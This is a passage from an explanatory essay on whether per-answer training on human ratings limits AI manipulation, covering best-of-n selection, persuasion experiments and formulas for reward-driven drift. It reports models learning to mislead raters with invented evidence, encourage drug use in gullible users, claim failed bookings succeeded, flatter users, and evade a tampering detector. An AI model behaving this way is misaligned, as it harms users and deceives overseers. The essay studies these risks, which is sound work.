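This formula doesn't include the number of future ratings in the objective. An argument that could give Hugh alien values would presumably be extremely rare, if it exists at all, and a small search would almost certainly miss it. Answer B is far more ordinary. If a model writes something like it in one draft out of 20, a search of 16 drafts is more likely than not to find one. Limiting the search therefore protects much better against exotic arguments than against ordinary false reassurance.

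Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had developed a similar guarantee for AI systems in general. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, which she called quantilization. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from a top share. Picking from the top 10% makes any single action at most 10 times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 10 times that of an action drawn from the original distribution. If it picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

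The same reasoning applies to picking the best of n drafts. The rater can't pick an answer unless the model drafts it, so selection makes any answer at most n times as likely as in a single draft, however the rater ranks the drafts. Suppose one draft in 10,000 would lead to a $50,000 repair and the rest would do no harm. The expected cost is $5 for a single draft and at most $80 for the best of 16.

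Both guarantees are relative to the starting distribution, so a limit of 16 times the usual harm isn't very reassuring if a model's ordinary drafts often mislead people. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which matters for a system that repeatedly answers the same kinds of question.

Strong training can exceed this limit because it changes how likely the model is to give each answer, whereas the best-of-n calculation assumes a fixed model. Developers could collect the best of 16 answers to many questions, train the model to imitate them, and repeat the process with the new model. If the imitation is perfect and raters always choose a persuasive false answer when there is one, two rounds have the same effect as picking the best of 256 answers from the original model. Three rounds correspond to 4,096 answers and four to 65,536. If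 persuasive false answers start at 1 in 10,000, their share rises to 0.16% after one round, 2.5% after two, 34% after three and 99.9% after four, although no rater compares more than 16 answers at a time. In practice the share would rise more slowly, or might not rise at all, because models imitate imperfectly and raters often choose true answers.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Under the usual formula, training that reaches its ideal result multiplies the odds of answer B relative to answer A by e^((9 − 6)/β), where 9 and 6 are their ratings and β is the strength of the penalty. The odds rise about 20-fold when β is 1 and about 22,000-fold when β is 0.3. The penalty therefore limits the search only while it is strong, and a strong penalty also limits improvements developers want. A model that reasons before it answers can also try out and discard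 arguments the rater never sees, so counting finished drafts would miss part of the search.

### Recognising a manipulative answer

Even if training can search hard enough to find a strong false argument, someone who can spot it could still protect the rater. In a later exchange with Dai, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. In his clearest case, which resembles picking the best of n drafts, an attacker generates many messages and sends the one that seems most likely to manipulate the target. An equally sophisticated defender would predict the same effect and could block the message or explain the error.

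Dai was thinking of an attack that looks like a normal conversation about philosophy or morality but steers towards a particular conclusion. It might rest on a false claim that neither the person nor their AI could detect. Christiano acknowledged that the attacker has one advantage, which is that only the attacker has seen the rejected messages. A defender might see that a message pushes the reader towards a conclusion but be unable to tell whether the argument is simply good or the attacker picked it from many for its effect.

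Christiano expected the defender to notice after a few messages that the errors were consistently in the same direction. The per-answer objective gives the AI no reward for spreading manipulation over many messages, but a rater who sees only one answer can't use such a pattern to detect manipulation within it. A developer who examines thousands of answers might still notice a pattern, and showing raters some of the rejected drafts could also help.

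Christiano's claim is about a defender as capable as the attacker. It offers no reassurance if the rater is weaker than the AI, because the AI may be able to produce arguments whose flaws the rater can't see. *In defense of maximization* proposes giving the overseer help from AI systems of comparable power. These systems could point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or two of them could argue for rival proposals while the overseer moderates. Slightly weaker systems could check the rating process in advance for problems that would compromise it immediately. Christiano thought these measures could plausibly be enough, though he said he would be more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

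The help has to keep up with the AI it is checking. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then left the detector unchanged and trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector signaled tampering, ending the episode if the signal was strong. The new agent eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode.

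A helper much less capable than the AI could catch answer B just by pointing out that nobody could tell from the homeowner's description whether the crack was harmless.

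## What experiments show a single message can do

The risk from picking the best of n drafts depends on what share of a model's drafts are both false and persuasive. Experiments rarely measure that share directly, and instead measure how much a message changes people's views or how often people accept a wrong answer.

Most of the large experiments measure political attitudes, and a reader who moves from 50 to 57 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A rater who gives answer B a 9 has made one, so experiments with known right answers are closer to the homeowner's case. But the political experiments are larger, and they vary things that the others mostly hold fixed, such as model size and whether the reader can reply.

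### Political messages

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford, led three of the largest experiments. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg's team had 24 models write 720 messages on 10 political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but with sharply diminishing returns. This supports the view that a single answer has limited power to persuade. If models are already close to a ceiling, a far more capable AI would be only slightly more persuasive in a single message.

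The newest models in that experiment, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, date from 2024 or earlier, as Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives slightly later figures, from a study of 76,977 British adults and 707 issues. Most participants talked with a model, but some only read a 200-word message. A conversation with GPT-4o moved attitudes 2.94 points (41%) more than its message did, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.60 points (52%). The messages alone therefore moved attitudes by about 7 points in both cases. GPT-4.5 probably took about five times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, so the similar results fit the idea of a plateau, although they come from separate studies.

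Newer models are more persuasive in conversation than older ones. Chen and colleagues' first experiment, in August 2025, compared four chatbots with a 30-to-60-second campaign video about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. An earlier comparison using Claude 3.5 had found no clear difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against human persuaders. The AI systems moved attitudes by about 13.9 points, while elite debaters moved them by 8.3. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

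These tests used conversations, so they don't show whether the persuasiveness of single messages from 2026 models still plateaus as models get larger. Later training also affects persuasiveness. In the 2025 conversations, two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but differed in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team predicted a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from training a model with 100 times the computing power used for the largest ones. Later training includes training on ratings, which could still make models more persuasive even if increasing their size does not.

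### What a conversation adds

In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message had 66% to 71% of the effect of a conversation. Restricting an AI to one message would therefore remove about a third of its influence on attitudes. Rewarding the AI one answer at a time probably removes less, because the user can still raise objections and the AI can still answer them.

By contrast, Lisa Argyle and colleagues found in *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (2025) that interaction added little to the effect of one generic message. Their experiments may have been too small to detect a difference, since Hackenburg and colleagues describe the earlier work as smaller in scale. If attitudes vary by 20 points around what a participant's starting view would predict, an experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

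The content of the conversation may matter too. In the 2025 experiments, the most effective instruction was to offer many facts and pieces of evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of attitude change. Telling the model to begin by drawing out the user's own views worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. A conversation might therefore add little if it mostly encourages reflection, and more if it keeps introducing new claims.

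This also means that the comparison with a 200-word message mixes two things, because a conversation lets the user reply and also gives the AI room to write more. The 2026 experiments help separate them. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per reply and made it wait about a minute and a half before each one. The conversations had as many turns as before, but the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. A reader who finished a single 1,500-word answer could see as many claims as in a whole conversation, so the result for the 200-word message probably understates how persuasive one answer can be.

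When Chen and colleagues gave models the same instruction to rely on information, three became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

These changes in attitude fade, but not immediately. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people in the 2025 experiments retained 36% to 42% of the original effect. In the 2026 experiments, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original, after five to ten months. Both results are for conversations, and the effect of a single message might fade at a different rate. Fading helps protect people who decide later, such as voters persuaded months before an election, but it doesn't change the reward when the rater scores the answer right after reading it.

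### Choosing each reply for its persuasiveness

The 2025 experiments also come close to testing what happens when training selects answers for persuasion one at a time. The team used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a participant's belief would change, given the conversation so far. They then applied the best-of-n procedure at each turn. The persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies, depending on the study, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade most.

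It is an imperfect test of the per-answer objective, for two reasons. Participants reported their attitudes only before and after the whole conversation, so the score for an early reply probably reflected its expected effect by the end, and a reply could score well by winning trust for later arguments. The score also predicted persuasion rather than approval, and an answer can produce one without the other.

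Selection had a clear effect on open-source models, adding 2.3 points on average. It raised the small model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. The largest relative gain from any training for persuasion was 51%. Selection added only 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This smaller gain supports the view that rewarding one answer at a time limits the harm.

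The gains came with a loss of accuracy. Among the open-source models, selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Asking for information lowered accuracy more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when asked for information and 78% of the time under other instructions.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the team told a large Llama model to use made-up information, the model made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. That is only mildly reassuring, because rewarding persuasion can increase false claims even without favouring them, as long as readers don't penalise them. Readers in the 2026 experiments mostly didn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05)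 with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the per-answer objective most directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on ratings. Each episode had one question, one answer and one score, and nobody told the model to deceive.

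In two of the three set-ups, a model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The reward came from a general reward model trained on public votes between chatbot answers in one, and from a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments in the other. In the third, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed two simple tests, which imitated how people checked code. New raters then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

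| | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of them. If we treat it as constant, we can calculate how many more wrong answers the raters approved. Each newly approved wrong answer adds one approval and one rating error, while each newly rejected right answer adds a rating error but removes an approval. The rise in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the rises in approvals and rating errors, or about 8, 11 and 14 out of every 100 answers. In programming, the rise in approved wrong answers accounts for the entire gain in approval.

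The trained models learned to argue better for wrong choices. Before training, a model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more relevant and convincing. In one example, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. When trained models wrote programs, the code was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own quick tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

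These results are strong evidence that persuasion within one answer can be more than shallow. Raters became worse at rating answers even though the restriction to one answer was in place throughout. The team also trained models on true correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled raters far less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding models for seeming right rather than being right, and not from reinforcement learning itself.

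The experiment is old, its models were tiny by current standards (about 7 billion parameters), and its raters worked under time pressure. A stronger model might give more correct answers and so rely less on convincing wrong ones, but its mistakes might be harder to find.

### Explanations for a wrong verdict

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of a short explanation in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*. They showed 1,192 people news headlines or trivia statements. Participants rated how true each one was from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

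For false headlines, a bare verdict of "true" raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a bare verdict of "false" lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The verdict alone accounted for most of the change in both cases, which suggests that restricting an Oracle to yes-or-no answers may not be enough to make it safe.

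Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This may be partly because honest explanations often confirm what people already think, leaving less to change. More reassuringly, explanations for false headlines were less convincing when their reasoning was invalid, though this would not protect people from valid reasoning based on false premises. Higher scores on a test of careful thinking gave participants no clear protection.

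In everyday use, an AI is mistaken more often than it is instructed to deceive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied people using an AI that was sometimes mistaken. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time.

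Explanations made people follow the AI more often but didn't make them more accurate. Reliance rose at least as much when the prediction was wrong as when it was right. The neutral style had the clearest effect, while the extremely persuasive style, with its exaggerated language, had less. Exaggeration seems to make persuasion somewhat less effective. But rewarding the AI one answer at a time doesn't favour exaggeration, and in this experiment a plain explanation was enough to make people follow the AI more often.

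### Arguing for a wrong answer

A stricter test is to have an AI argue for an answer it has reason to think is wrong, while the listener earns money for answering correctly. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a quiz, with 888 quiz takers in the main study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on about half the questions and a wrong one on the rest. The exchanges were short, with about two turns and 70 words from the AI per question.

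People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones, a loss of 15.1 points. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 caused a loss of 17.5 points.

In proportion to the answers each could change, Claude's truthful arguments were substantially more effective than its false ones. The truthful arguments removed about 41% of the errors people would have made alone (12.2 out of 29.8 points), while the false arguments overturned about 22% of their correct answers (15.1 out of 70.2). The loss was larger in points because people had more correct answers to lose than errors to fix.

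*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such an advantage. The researchers chose 30 questions about science, logic and probability that people found hard, and in the first experiment 123 students discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. Before the conversations, the students were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing between the two options. The researchers picked the last question because the student was unsure of it, and the AI always disagreed with the student's answer. Students switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be chance. The team estimated that about 40% would have switched anyway, given how unsure they were.

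The two experiments are consistent if the truth's advantage comes mostly from what listeners already know. Quiz takers who were right 70% of the time had some knowledge to weigh against a false argument, while the students had very little. Jones and colleagues found across their four experiments that the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident. This agrees with Shah's expectation that short-sighted training would help most when the rater is more capable than the AI. On a question about foundations, the homeowner, like the students, has little knowledge to weigh against a false argument.

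The first experiment also gives a rough measure of how much earlier answers matter. Before the last question, some students had talked with an AI that got all four earlier questions right, and others with one that got two of the four right. The researchers told them the correct answer each time. On the last question, the AI with the perfect record persuaded 96% of students to accept a false answer, and the AI with the mixed record persuaded 71%. The groups had only 24 and 21 people, but the gap suggests that earned trust makes a false answer considerably more persuasive. Rewarding one answer at a time would still leave much of the 71% persuasion rate in place.

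An AI with no track record could also mislead people. In the first conversation, an AI argued against correct answers that some students had given with high confidence, and it persuaded 61% of these students to switch to the wrong answer. These conversations averaged six messages. In a later experiment by the same team, simply stating the supposed answer was much less persuasive than a conversation. A full written argument in one message would probably fall in between.

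### Judges who hear one adviser

Researchers who study how people could supervise more capable AI systems use a set-up called consultancy. One AI adviser argues for an answer, and a less knowledgeable judge decides whether to accept it. In the usual version, the adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time. A rater who reads one persuasive answer is in much the same position as the judge.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 advise human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The judges were right 51.25% of the time before hearing its advice and 48.75% afterwards. When two AI systems argued for opposing answers, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with accuracy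 falling by 1.3% with one adviser and rising by 6.9% with debate.

An average near 50% shows that hearing a capable adviser gave the judges no overall help in finding the truth. A judge who believed everything would also have scored 50%. We can't infer from this average how many false arguments succeeded, because correct advice can offset the harm from incorrect advice.

An adviser can also mislead a model that replaces the human judge. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, without any instructions about what to believe, one adviser lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. The adviser persuaded it to abandon some correct answers, so training that uses models as raters may have the same problem.

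More capable advisers may do more harm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in human consultancies, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An adviser can do that in a single answer by leaving something out.

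These experiments have an important weakness as a guide to training, because their design makes the adviser argue for a wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make consultancy look artificially bad. An ordinary assistant chooses its own answer, and on many questions a capable one will choose correctly. The results therefore show how judges cope with a false case once it appears, but not how often training would produce one.

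Evidence on that second question is scarce. Wen and colleagues found that training on ratings made wrong answers more convincing but no less common. More recently, according to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and co-authors (2026) found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI's ratings.

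## How separate ratings add up to one policy

Those experiments measured how a message or conversation affects the people who read it. Training uses many such encounters to shape a single model, which then answers everyone. A weakness that raters share can therefore affect people who never rate anything.

### From one rating to every later answer

Suppose a homeowner gives answer B a 9. The training algorithm compares this with the rating it expected, say 7, and adjusts the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. One simple method makes this adjustment:

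Δθ = η (r − b) ∇log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, η is a small step size, r is the rating and b is the expected rating. ∇log π is the direction of weight change that makes answer a to question s more likely. Because B's rating of 9 is above the expected 7, B becomes slightly more likely.

The model has no separate weights for this homeowner's question, so the adjustment also changes its other answers. For a different question s′ and answer a′, the effect is approximately:

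Δ log π(a′ | s′) ≈ η (r − b) × [∇log π(a′ | s′) · ∇log π(a | s)]

The part in brackets measures how much a change that favours one answer also favours the other. It is probably large for a reassuring answer about a crack in a ceiling and close to zero for a recipe. One rating has a tiny effect, but if thousands of homeowners rate reassurance higher than the algorithm expected, their ratings push the weights in much the same direction.

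Many developers train a reward model on the raters' judgments and use it to score the AI's answers. If the raters shared a weakness for confident reassurance, the reward model can learn to favor it and apply that preference to far more answers than people could read, including answers to questions no rater ever saw.

After training, the developer runs copies of the same weights for every user, so the answers are all biased in the same direction even though none is chosen for its effect on another.

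### How far a small advantage can go

The penalty for moving too far from the starting model lets us calculate where training would end up if it worked perfectly. With that penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises:

Σ π(a) [r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a))]

The sum runs over all possible answers to a question, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, the expression in square brackets has the same value for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, training could still gain by moving a little probability from the second to the first. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives:

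π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

This example uses illustrative numbers. Ratings run from 0 to 1. Persuasive false answers make up 1% of the starting model's answers about wall cracks, and raters score them 0.1 higher on average than the rest. If β is 0.02, training multiplies their odds by e^(0.1/0.02) = e^5, or about 148. The odds start at 1 to 99 and end at about 1.5 to 1, so their share rises from 1% to about 60%.

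The total harm is then:

Harm = answers × share false × share acted on × loss per case

Suppose homeowners ask 1,000,000 questions about cracks, act on half of the answers and lose €2,000 each time they act on a persuasive false one. Before training, the total is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × €2,000 = €10 million. After training it is €600 million. The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty:

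| Penalty strength, β | Share of persuasive false answers after training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | €10 million |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | €27 million |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | €69 million |
| 0.02 | 60% | €600 million |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | €996 million |

No single answer in this example causes more than €2,000 in damage, and raters rate the false answers higher by only a tenth of the scale.

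The calculation assumes that ratings vary equally widely for both kinds of answer. The spread matters because the formula favours the highest-rated answers, whatever the averages are. Suppose β is 0.02 and ratings follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for persuasive false answers and 0.05 for the others. The share of persuasive false answers then rises to only 17%, because more of the very highest ratings go to other answers. With the two standard deviations swapped, the share rises to 92%. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by helping the model write true answers that raters find excellent, even if the average true answer still scores lower.

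Actual training may also stop well short of the ideal result, so 60% shows what the incentive favours and isn't a forecast.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

With enough ratings, random mistakes largely cancel. Some raters score an answer too high and others too low, so the average is close to what it should be. Suppose each rating of a false answer equals its deserved score, plus a shared bias of 0.1, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings:

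| Number of ratings | Typical random error in the average | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |

The shared bias never shrinks. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of people makes training follow the bias more reliably.

The harms don't cancel out either. If the model frightens one homeowner into paying for an unnecessary inspection, that doesn't help another homeowner whose foundations are moving.

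A shared policy also makes the total number of false answers less predictable. If each of a million answers had an independent 1% chance of being false, the total would almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300. When one policy produces all the answers, the total depends mostly on what that policy learned. It could be 10,000 or 600,000, and the developer may not know which.

### Nearly independent judgements

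Shah claimed that small errors in approval are unlikely to reward catastrophes. In response, other AI safety researchers joined his 2020 discussion with Ngo and debated whether separately judged actions could add up to something dangerous.

Alex Turner, who took Shah's side, compared two AIs. One maximises an imperfect measure of how much fun Turner has that day, and might take over the world to do it. The other chooses actions that Turner would approve of, and he approves of those he thinks will lead to a fun adventure. Turner argued that the second AI becomes dangerous only if many nearly independent judgements happen to combine into a dangerous course of action. He thought this was quite possible but was not convinced it would happen.

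Ngo denied that the judgements were independent, because Turner would judge every action by whether it leads to a fun adventure. A mistaken idea of what leads to one could affect all of his judgements.

The chance that a rater approves an entire dangerous plan depends on whether the rater's mistakes are independent. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the rater has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the rater approves the whole plan is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. If one false belief would cause all ten mistakes, and the rater has a 10% chance of holding it, the chance is 10%.

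Turner also questioned whether an AI that manipulates people for approval would go on to seek power, since it can do one without the other. He later acknowledged that he had been thinking of an AI that reasons short-sightedly, while Ngo was discussing short-sighted training, which might not produce such an AI.

Abram Demski, who agreed with part of Ngo's criticism, asked what kind of error could occur without undermining Shah's claim. His example was an AI that learns to imitate an imagined hierarchy of people, in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Demski thought random errors would be fine if they affected the answers to different questions independently. But if a wrong conclusion about human values influenced many other answers, he expected the same kind of trouble as with long-horizon rewards. He did not know how to build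 this distinction into a definition of short-sighted training.

For a question-answering AI, Demski's distinction matters more than the number of judgements. Raters who like reassurance make correlated errors, and because the AI uses the same weights for every question, training on those errors also affects its answers to new questions. Turner's argument still holds to some extent for a coordinated plan, which fails if raters reject one of its essential steps. But when the problem is a widespread bias, each false reassurance does harm on its own, so the harm adds up even if raters catch half of them.

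Tests should also be able to distinguish a bias from a plan. A model with a bias towards reassurance will reassure a new user as readily as an old one, whereas a model following a plan might answer differently depending on how much the user already trusts it, or behave better when there are signs of an inspection. Developers could look for such differences by asking the same question with and without the earlier conversation. Finding none would be evidence against a plan, but the bias may still be costing homeowners hundreds of millions of euros.

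### Training for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win approval for single messages spreads faults across its answers. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote competing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between the messages. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the message that most readers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' reasons.

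Only the readers' choice between the current messages counted, as under the per-answer objective. The researchers also instructed the models to stay truthful. After training, GPT-4o checked messages on new products, candidates and stories for faults. The second version of the training gave these results:

| Share of messages with this fault | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
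| Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou describe the largest change as a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is about 31 more false posts per 1,000. The odds of disinformation roughly tripled, whereas the odds in the wall-crack example rose 148-fold. But this was one short round of training on about 1,000 examples per task, and a company could repeat it many times.

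Llama's posts were the exception, becoming more popular with the simulated readers while containing less disinformation. Training for approval therefore does not always favour false claims. Whether it does depends on which changes the model happens to find and which of them the readers like.

In one case, a trained model wrote that a watch cover was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The readers saw only the competing pitches, so they couldn't tell that the model had invented this detail and had no reason to mark it down. The homeowner is in the same position when an answer says that a crack is cosmetic.

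In the only comparison of messages that involved real people, they preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This suggests that training a model on simulated approval can make its messages more appealing to real people, at least for sales. We can't tell from this whether real buyers would have noticed the false claims.

### Misleading only some users

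A shared policy can treat users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In some conversations, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. In others, they asked for political opinions, wanted advice about a risky choice or tried to make a booking that the system could not complete.

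The encouragement and political conversations had one AI turn each, so they match the per-answer objective. The other two kinds had two AI turns each, and training added up the ratings from both turns.

The starting model behaved well almost everywhere, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In a single-turn example, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model said a small hit was a great idea. In the booking conversations, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

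In the first experiments, every user would reward such answers. The team then repeated the encouragement experiment with a user group in which only 2% would reward them. Each prompt included notes on the user's history and character, and the notes for this 2% described them as gullible or easily influenced. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while still giving the others sensible advice.

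The formula for the ideal result of training shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose a harmful answer scores 0.5 higher than a sensible one with gullible users, who make up 2% of the population, and 0.5 lower with everyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, the harmful answer's average advantage is 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48, so training discourages it. If the prompt shows what kind of user is asking, the formula applies to each kind separately, and the harmful answer's advantage with gullible users is 0.5 whatever their share of the population. A smaller group provides fewer examples to learn from, but training still favours the same answer for them.

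Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about them. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. Hiding information about the rater therefore gives some protection against targeting, but none against a weakness most raters share, such as a liking for reassurance.

The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, and still expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective as training methods improve. The comparison shows that a model can learn targeted manipulation without a long horizon, but it doesn't show that short horizons are as dangerous as long ones.

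Language models played all the users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. The experiments therefore show what training does when such users exist, but not how many real people rate answers the way those users do.

### The GPT-4o update

The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows the same mechanism in a product that had 500 million weekly users, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

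OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward from users' clicks. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can have a large effect of this kind. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.05 lower than a candid one on the main signal but 0.15 higher on users' clicks, and β is again 0.02. If clicks make up 10% of the reward, the flattering answer has a net disadvantage of 0.03, and training cuts its odds to about a fifth of what they were. If clicks make up 40%, it has a net advantage of 0.03, and training multiplies its odds by about 4.5. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

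Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to rely on the positive user feedback, which is unlikely to reveal faults that users like.

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

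OpenAI also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory allowed the model in the 2% experiment to pick out gullible users, so developers have reason to check how a model treats different people as well as how it behaves on average.

### Selection that looks further ahead

This section has so far assumed that the reward depends on only one answer. But developers also choose between models, and those choices can depend on results over many answers. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the effects of running short-sighted training inside an outer process that selects among the trained systems.

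One test is a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs half a point now but adds a full point to the next round's reward. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. An agent trained only on the current reward should still defect, because the extra point arrives too late to count. Cooperation in this test stands for any investment in the future, even a harmful one such as building trust to exploit later.

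Agents trained with a simple short-sighted method defected as intended. The researchers then trained a population of these agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. Agents that had cooperated in one round did better in the next, so this copying made them more common. In large populations, agents often ended up cooperating, even though each agent's own training still ignored the future.

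A short-sighted objective can fail even without an outer process. In three of five runs with another common method, Q-learning, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly cooperated just after it had cooperated before. As a result, it credited the current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

Something similar could happen in a chat assistant if the trust a user formed last week raises this week's ratings. Training would then credit a warm answer for goodwill that earlier warm answers had earned. The assistant may be unable to see earlier conversations, just as the agent in the game could not see its previous action.

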